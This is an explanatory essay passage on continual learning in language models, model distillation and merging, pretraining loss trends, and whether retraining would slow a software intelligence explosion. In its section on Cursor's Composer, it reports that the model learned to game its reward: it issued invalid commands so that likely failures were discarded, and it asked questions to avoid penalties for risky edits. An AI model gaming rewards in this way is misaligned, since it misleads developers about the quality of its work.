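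A network can also become worse at learning, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In many networks, a neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If training changes a neuron's weights so that the sum is well below zero for every input, the neuron always outputs zero, and a slight change to its weights makes no difference. All its slopes are then zero, so gradient descent on the loss cannot revive it. If this happens to more neurons with each new task, fewer remain to learn the next one.

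Large weights cause a similar problem, because steps of a given size change them proportionally less. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare and others found that networks trained by standard methods on long series of tasks gradually lost plasticity, until they learned no better than shallow networks. Occasionally resetting a few little-used neurons to random values prevented this by restoring some of a new network's variety.

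### Replay, small updates and separate memories

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old data with the new. If the small model trains on both of its examples in turn, its weights settle at 3 and −1. Replay takes extra computation, and the developer must still have the old data.

Factories often don't keep all their sensor data because their machines generate too much of it. Yet a model that predicts when machines need maintenance must learn each new product configuration while older ones stay in production. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration.

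A developer without the old data can use the old model instead. In this form of self-distillation, the developer trains the new model on new material while also training it to keep its probabilities close to the old model's.

Another approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, which might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 entries, 0.4 per cent as many. The addition can still interfere with old abilities while it is in use, but removing it restores the original model exactly.

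A change this small can hold only a limited amount of new learning. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and says that turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them. The result also depends on which experiences go into the update. *SPRInG* (2026) describes a system that adapts to individual users and trains only on interactions that suggest a user's preferences have changed. This worked 8 per cent better than training on every interaction.

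Researchers have also tried giving the network a separate memory. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, while the cortex changes slowly. Google's Titans design places a small memory network beside the main network and keeps the main network's weights fixed. When an input is surprising, meaning that it produces a large gradient, the memory network takes a small gradient step to store it. A later design, Hope, chains together blocks that update at different rates, so the fast ones can absorb new material while the slow ones preserve the old.

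*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in the context window. With ordinary in-context learning, learning the second language made the models forget the first. A version with three of Hope's memory levels nearly matched the results for learning a single language.

The largest Titans model in these experiments had 760 million weights, and the largest model built entirely on Hope had 1.3 billion. Such memories would also make a popular service more expensive to run, because chips work efficiently when they process many users' requests together with the same weights, which is harder if every user has a different memory. Bing Liu, the author of a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Hope's designers were "probably just making the model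 forget a little bit less".

### Changing subjects and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved the financial results by almost 40 per cent. Nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage, so a system can forget even when its weights stay the same. Self-distillation was the only method that finished all three subjects at or above its starting level.

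The results were different when facts changed. The researchers took monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on facts that had changed between copies. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

Self-distillation now did badly. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because it blended the new facts with what the model had learned before. GEPA learned the changed facts best but scored only 0.24 on them, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning averaged 1.6 points above the starting level on changed facts without the same damage to unchanged ones. However, its performance got worse on a third task, predicting from annual reports whether a company's shares would rise, where the signal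 was much noisier.

A developer therefore has to know whether new material should add to what the model knows or replace it. The study used one fairly small model, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for larger ones.

A model may store a new fact but not use it. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that the clothing chain H&M left Russia but still recommends its shops to somebody in Moscow. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, presents ImprintBench, which tests for such failures. The benchmark draws on news events, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users. It tests whether a system can acquire a fact, replace an outdated one, work out an indirect reference, combine new facts with old knowledge, notice without prompting that a fact is relevant, and recognise what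 it doesn't know. The researchers found systematic failures both in systems that retrieve stored text and in those that train on it.

Practice should also make a learner better at problems it has never met. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer, one for each worked example the model requests, and 16 for failing a puzzle. A system first worked through 25 kinds of puzzle eight times each, with a new grid every time. The researchers then froze it, tested it on 100 new grids from the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had never seen, and compared its penalties with those of the same system without memory.

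| Model | What it kept | Cost saved on familiar puzzles | Cost saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Worked examples | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes, with expert instructions to store a program for each puzzle | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Worked examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A program for each puzzle, stored automatically | 65% | 3% |
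| Qwen3.5-9B | Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The 7 and 3 per cent are within the margin of error of zero. Notes and programs helped with repeated puzzles, but only the change in weights clearly helped with new ones. Qwen had learned from GLM, the stronger of the two models, so Lenton and colleagues also let Qwen use notes that GLM had written. At best, these saved 34 per cent on familiar puzzles.

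This is good evidence that weights can hold a general skill that current notes do not capture. It is much weaker evidence that a model can teach itself such a skill while it works, because Qwen learned by imitating moves that GLM supplied. When the researchers tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation instead, neither worked.

### Models that learn after release

At least one widely used language model has its weights updated based on users' reactions. The model is Composer, which the company Cursor makes for writing software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it has not become worse.

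In a comparative test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also learned ways to earn reward without doing better work. At first Cursor discarded attempts that contained invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

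Composer is updated often, but each update needs an enormous amount of feedback, and everybody gets the same new version. Its training isn't designed to make it remember a single correction from one programmer, as the programmer would expect a colleague to.

Other products are narrower or not yet released. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes factory software from MVTec that can adapt to changes in production. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that the start-up Noeri has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning after release. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) discussed a possible model from Ilya Sutskever's company that would adapt to each user. One commentator in the article warned that constant learning might change the model's nature unexpectedly.

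### An eager learner or a better notebook?

Sutskever thinks learning on the job should be central to how people picture superintelligence. In his interview with Patel, he said that humans have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn the rest as they need it. He thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" and the success of pretraining have led people to imagine instead a finished mind that can already do everything.

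He would release "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little about medicine or programming at first, and would learn to be a doctor or a programmer after its release, through a period of trial and error in each job.

Patel added that copies of such a model could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned. The result would be one model able to do every job in the economy, even if it had never improved its own design.

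This picture requires a model that can learn from little experience and keep what it learns without losing older skills. Patel's version also requires a way to combine what the copies learn. But Composer needs billions of tokens for each update, and the methods tested on Qwen3-8B either made the model forget old facts or taught it few new ones.

Others think that models can do without such a breakthrough. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, proposes that a model finish each task by writing short notes to keep permanently in its context window and detailed documentation to look up when needed. It gives an example with invented numbers. A model has a window of a million tokens and reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each, the other half fills up in:

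500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

If the notes total 1,000 tokens a day, it would last 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. Developers could also use reinforcement learning to improve the notes, by rewarding a model when a fresh copy does well using the model's notes.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei places in-context learning somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

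The two sides disagree partly about what a job requires. Much of what a new employee learns is easy to write down, such as where the files are and which customers want to be addressed in German. A model can get that from notes, which it reads far faster than a person does. But people find it hard to write down how to ride a bicycle or how to recognise a promising research idea. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning mostly recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones.

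The grid-puzzle results support that distinction, though only for two fairly cheap models. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also accepts part of the distinction, since it leaves gains in general intelligence to the next generation of models. On that view, a company's assistant would get better at unfamiliar problems only when its developer trained a new model.

### Copying the weights and teaching another model

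A developer can copy a trained model's abilities, because everything it learned in training is stored as a list of numbers. People have to learn each skill separately, so a hundred surgeons each need their own training.

Pretraining Beam took almost four weeks, but a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer its 1,000 gigabytes of weights in about 13 minutes. The copy has all of the original's abilities, including any that nobody has noticed, though each copy still needs chips to run on.

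Another company can build on the copy. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor based Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Cursor could therefore add to Kimi's abilities without repeating the training that produced them.

Weights only work in the architecture they came from. To move abilities into a smaller or different network, developers use distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text. After "She poured the tea into a", a text contains only one next word. A teacher might give "cup" 60 per cent, "mug" 25 and "flask" 5, so the student learns about several good continuations.

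A student that only copies the teacher's successful work may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them. Lenton and colleagues therefore let Qwen play and trained it on what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen reached.

Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same version of a model with 8 billion weights, which scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4 per cent and took 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth as many. These figures exclude the training of the larger model, which has to be done first, but that model can then teach any number of others.

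Distillation can also give a small model an ability that it almost entirely lacks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Qwen3-8B on chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Before training, the model never completed a chain of three or more steps. After training on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains, 20 per cent of five-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. A student model can therefore learn a skill quickly but remain unreliable at longer tasks.

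### Merging what copies have learned

If copies of a model learn different things, a developer may want to combine what they learned in one model. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists model merging among the ways to update a model without the usual gradient steps. The simplest versions average the weights of several models, or add together the changes in each model's weights since the models were identical.

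The model with two inputs shows when adding the changes works. Suppose two copies start with both weights at 1. One learns that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3, which raises its first weight by 2. The other learns that inputs of 0 and 1 should give 5, which raises its second weight by 4. Adding both changes to the original gives weights of 3 and 5, and the merged model gets both examples right.

Suppose the second copy instead learns that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 8. Gradient descent raises both of its weights by 3. Adding the two copies' changes gives weights of 6 and 4, so the merged model outputs 6 instead of 3 on the first example and 10 instead of 8 on the second. Weights of 3 and 5 would still fit both examples, but adding the changes doesn't produce them because both copies changed the first weight independently. Merging therefore tends to work best when the copies have changed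 little since they separated and their changes don't overlap much.

Models trained from different random weights are harder still to merge. In the earlier example of two weights applied in turn, averaging two perfect settings gave a wrong answer. In a large network, the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. The neuron that detects edges in one network may be in the same position as one that detects red in another, and averaging them may produce a neuron that does neither job. Researchers can sometimes match up the neurons first, but networks that learned different features have no exact match. If the architectures differ, the weights may not even correspond one to one.

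In those cases the developer can merge the abilities by further training. The developer can distil several models into one, as Kim and colleagues did with their ensemble, or pool the copies' experience and train one set of weights on all of it, as Cursor does with its users' interactions. Lenton and colleagues tried pooling on a small scale by training one model on the puzzles of one, two or four users at once, each with 25 kinds of puzzle. The model became better at unfamiliar puzzles as the number of users grew.

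## How far does the need to train limit the pace of progress?

Developers can copy a trained model in minutes, but to get a better one they usually have to train again. How much this slows progress depends on how long a training run takes, how long companies wait between model generations, and how fast training methods improve in the meantime.

Beam and Trinity Large each took about a month to pretrain. The largest runs take longer. The pseudonymous commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), cites outside guesses of three to four months and estimates that two recent generations of OpenAI's models were five to six months apart. In early 2025, the gap between leading models was closer to one or two years, according to Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

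Training methods keep improving while a model trains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though it includes better data as well as better algorithms. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. If a company settles its methods at the start of a three-month run, the newest methods will be about 1.6 times as efficient as its own when the run ends. If it starts its next run a year after the first, they will be six times as efficient by then. So at the present pace, the wait between generations puts a company further behind than the run does. If efficiency doubled every month instead, the newest methods would be eight times as efficient by the end of a three-month run.

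AI models set new records faster than anyone could complete a large training run. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a record on its capabilities index between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. This is possible because several companies train models at once, continue their research during each run, and can improve models they have already pretrained.

### Scores on many tests at once

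A single test is a poor guide to the long-run pace, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, using this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* the difficulty of the test, and *k* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On a test with an invented *k* of 4, that steady improvement would look like this:

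| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 1% |
| 1 | −0.55 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 99% |

Progress would seem to surge in the middle and halt at the end if this test were the only measure. The method also has a weakness, because it treats ability as one number. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than the formula predicted, and worse on a test that involved images.

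Epoch's index applies the same method on a different scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The top score among ordinary models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The top score among reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Both trends are roughly straight lines, so progress on this index sped up once and then held its new pace, based on data to 1 September 2026.

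The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three measures, the best fit was a straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, although several curves that keep getting steeper also did well. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

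### Two companies publish their losses

Test scores reflect both pretraining and everything developers do afterwards. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released figures for pretraining alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is key to understanding progress in AI, and gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, for the company's models since GPT-3.5.

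Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured the models' loss on a fixed set of text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. After February it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further large changes in ability between 0.68 and 0.70. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new pace and nearly three years at the old one.

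However, the new pace is based on less than a year of data, and gw has a less dramatic explanation for it. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then a model from around March 2026 put two years of research into use at once. If gw is right, the earlier slope understates the normal pace of research and the later one overstates it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some early progress. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.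 Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

Anthropic published its own curve two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, gives these examples, with ability measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

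| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but ranked third in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a much lower loss. The two companies measure loss with different code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels.

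It remains unclear why OpenAI's loss started to fall so much faster in 2026 while broad measures of ability showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative suggestion that models differ in how well they use extra tokens of output. Loss does not capture this difference because it measures only how well a model predicts each token of an existing text.

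### An outside look at Anthropic

METR has also studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

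The central estimate, from AECI scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

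Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the acceleration also doesn't show in released models. Someone who looked only at those could see a single step up and otherwise no change of pace, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

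A pseudonymous blogger offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later. That would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, and METR thinks that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic has had a one-off benefit, its trend should now be a steeper straight line, whereas if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the line should keep getting steeper.

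Either way, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while it still had to train every model.

### Retraining when AI does the research

Davidson's note concerns a more extreme situation, in which AI does all AI research. Better AI would then find better methods sooner, and those methods would produce still better AI. If each round took less time than the last, progress would accelerate even with hardly any new chips. Researchers call this hypothetical period a software intelligence explosion. Nobody has observed one, so Davidson's figures come from simple models, not measurements. He presents them as rough and is not confident in the methods.

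He starts from an estimate that, without retraining, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends nine months finding better methods and then three months training a model with them. After five doublings, its AI finds improvements twice as fast, so the research takes four and a half months. Training still takes three months, so the full cycle takes seven and a half months, rather than the six it would take if the pace had doubled.

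To halve the whole cycle, the company must also halve the training run. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally able model with half the computation, in half the time, instead of a more able one. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

Retraining adds little to the total time if it means that the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings instead of every five. If each doubling takes a month at first, the first five take five months, the next five take two and a half, the next five one and a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds ten months, however many doublings follow. With six doublings in each group, it never exceeds twelve, which is 20 per cent longer. Retraining causes a larger proportional delay when progress would otherwise accelerate faster. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without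 retraining, and two were needed with it, the limit would rise from two months to four.

### Why the spreadsheet gives sixteen months

Davidson also simulated an explosion in a spreadsheet, where retraining had a much larger effect. The simulation begins just after a company has spent 100 days training the first AI that can do all AI research. In the version without retraining, the company devotes all the computation from that run to finding better algorithms, and each one improves the AI immediately. In the version with retraining, half the computation goes to research and half to further training, and a better algorithm helps only with training done after its discovery.

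Progress in this second version starts slowly. In the first 60 days, half the chips do as much computation as the original run did in 30 days. Better algorithms make that computation about twice as effective on average, so the total rises from 100 days' worth of training to only 160. By day 200, the total is 13 times the original according to the note's table, but 100 times according to its text.

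The table gives the number of months until the simulated ability becomes infinite. In reality, progress would run into some other limit first.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson highlights the increase from 5 months to 16, which assumes that three doublings are enough to double the pace. His central estimate is five, which is less favourable to an explosion. In the row closest to that estimate, the increase is from 8 months to 27.

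The spreadsheet and the simple theory differ mainly in how long training takes when the explosion begins. In the theory, developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so runs are already short by the time methods are improving ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the spreadsheet, research reaches that speed while a run still takes 100 days. That could happen if a company automated research suddenly and hadn't already tried to shorten training. If the first run takes 30 days instead of 100, retraining doubles the length of the explosion in the first two rows rather than roughly tripling it.

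METR found that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, which suggests that automation is arriving gradually and favours the theory. It is less clear that training runs are getting shorter. Davidson estimated in March 2025 that they took about three months, and outsiders' guesses for 2026 are three to four months. If these figures are right, companies have shortened the wait between model generations without shortening the training runs.

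Both calculations also assume that a company can finish a run sooner whenever the run needs less computation. But training steps have to run one after another. Trinity Large took about 139,000 steps of about 20 seconds each, and finishing them in a day would mean cutting each step to 0.6 seconds. Better methods may need fewer steps, or may work with smaller models, whose steps are quicker. Davidson accepts that if they don't, retraining could slow an explosion much more than he calculates.

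### Gains without a new pretraining run

Some improvements take effect without retraining from scratch. A developer can write better instructions for a model, give it better tools, or build software that lets it work through a long task by itself. Storing the weights with fewer digits lets the same chips run more copies of a model. A company can also continue to train an existing model, as Cursor does with Composer every few hours. Davidson left these gains out of his estimates that account for retraining, but he thinks large enough gains might allow a very fast intelligence explosion.

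Models have recently made large gains with little change in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3, released eleven months later, scored 18 points higher on Epoch's index, equal to three years of progress at the pace of ordinary models. This doesn't quite prove that a company can skip pretraining, because two models can have the same loss without sharing weights. A company might pretrain a new model to the same loss as an old one because the new model will be cheaper to run.

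Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress came from everything other than a lower loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, scores at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the record score for such models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. So if loss had stopped improving, progress might have continued at about half its speed. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The result also comes from a period when pretraining kept improving. If pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning might reach the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found.

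### Methods that nobody has written about

Davidson concludes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. Davidson is answering the objection that better algorithms would not help much if models ran out of things to learn from.

He worries least about the amount of text. Efficiency means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

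He takes the lack of writing about new methods more seriously. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code. If an AI invented a replacement, none of that material would exist for it. The AI could write a few papers about its invention, but they would teach its successors little, because models need far more examples than a person does. An AI might therefore fall behind human researchers in using the methods it invented, even if it matched them on older ones.

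Davidson calls the burden of fixing this a "paradigm tax". The AI could write many varied examples for each new method, but that takes computation, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. A company could instead avoid unfamiliar methods, but having fewer methods to try would also slow it down. The tax would disappear once somebody found a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as people do.

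A second difficulty is that data has to become better than anything people can supply. So far developers have mostly drawn on existing skill. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to imitate, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software into training tasks. Neither approach can take a model far beyond the people and programs it copies.

Davidson thinks AI could still produce better data than experts can. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so reinforcement learning can reward solutions that no person would have found. A developer can also let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train it to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own slower search in much this way, but Go can be simulated perfectly and its rules settle who won. It may take months to establish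 whether a research project was worth doing, and even then people may disagree.

His argument that progress would still accelerate depends on the handicap staying about the same. Suppose that successive advances would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and that poor data makes each take 1.5 times as long. They would then take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, so each would still take half as long as the one before. But if that multiplier doubled with every advance, from 1.5 to 3 to 6 and so on, each advance would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

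Davidson expects a constant handicap because every new method, whether the first or the tenth, starts without a library of human writing to train on. That is reasonable for the lack of data, but less obvious for data quality, since checking the data may get harder as it moves further beyond what people understand. He would be surprised if the two problems together made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. As partial support, he notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of human experts and that progress there may not have slowed.

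A shortage of data could matter more before and after an intelligence explosion than during it. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good judgement about which experiments to run, so Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Afterwards, an AI that excelled at research would still have to learn other jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson guesses that it could take over most work in competitive industries within a year, assuming that it needs no more experience than a person does and that companies are willing to share what they know.

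### If better methods need more computation

A more serious objection is that efficiency gains may depend on growing computation. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, and researchers may discover or benefit from them only when they have enough computation for larger training runs. The sixfold yearly gain comes from years when computation grew fast, so it may not continue in a software intelligence explosion, where computation by definition grows slowly.

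Davidson concedes that this could very plausibly block an explosion. The reason lies in *r*, which in growth models of this kind is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling in efficiency requires twice as much research as the one before, but the AI also works twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. Doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The number of doublings needed to double the pace is *r*/(*r* − 1), so Davidson's five corresponds to an *r* of 1.25.

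Suppose that methods would improve only half as fast if computation stopped growing. As Davidson explains, that would halve *r*:

| *r* | Doublings needed to double the pace | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | The same, with *r* halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

With the central estimate, each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last, so progress would slow down. Progress would still accelerate only in the most optimistic row. A constant handicap from poor data does not change *r*, so it would make an explosion take longer but not prevent it. Dependence on computation is more damaging because it lowers *r*.

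The evidence on this point is thin. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that METR's assessment counts against the most extreme view, that extra research effort barely helps unless computation also grows faster. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computation. But its computation was still growing, so the assessment cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

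Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to 机器之心, including some that set new records. That suggests a company can make a lot of progress without enormous single training runs. But those models may still have used more computation than their predecessors, and the experiments that led to them also used computation. After METR's assessment, Davidson thought an explosion somewhat more likely than before, but wrote that it "could still go either way".

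## Could a system that has to learn still leap ahead suddenly?

In a software intelligence explosion, each advance would still take time, though less than the one before. Some people expect a more abrupt change, with a single AI system going from unremarkable to far more capable than any person within days or weeks. Others think this can't happen because AI systems have to learn their abilities. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "leap", which can mean a jump during one training run, a jump from one model to the next, or a jump in how much AI changes the world.

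AlphaGo Zero shows that sudden jumps during training, between successive systems, and in effects on the wider world have little to do with one another. It improved smoothly during training, yet its final rating was more than 1,400 points above that of AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol only a year and a half earlier. Hardly anybody outside the game of Go had to change what they did. Induction heads, by contrast, form abruptly early in training, but practically every finished language model has them, so comparing released models would not reveal the jump.

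Effects on the world can also jump while ability rises steadily. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and every year AI learns to do one more of them almost instantly. The first year cuts the job from ten hours to nine, so a worker gets 11 per cent more done. The ninth year cuts it from two hours to one, which doubles the worker's output. In the tenth year the job no longer needs a person. Conversely, ability can jump without a sudden effect on the world if a company builds a far better model and keeps it to itself.

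### No knob for knowledge

The best-known argument that learning forces gradual progress comes from Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who later founded a brain-research company. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. A newly built machine might have that ability and still know nothing, and its knowledge couldn't simply be turned up like the heat on a stove.

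Hawkins accepts that machines could run a million times faster than a brain, but denies that they could acquire knowledge a million times faster, because most learning requires acting on the world and seeing what happens. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, he gives the example of a new house, which people get to know by walking from room to room and opening the doors. Similarly, to find out how common planets are around other stars, astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years. Hawkins makes an exception for fields such as mathematics, where a machine could learn much faster than a person. One result from such a field is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

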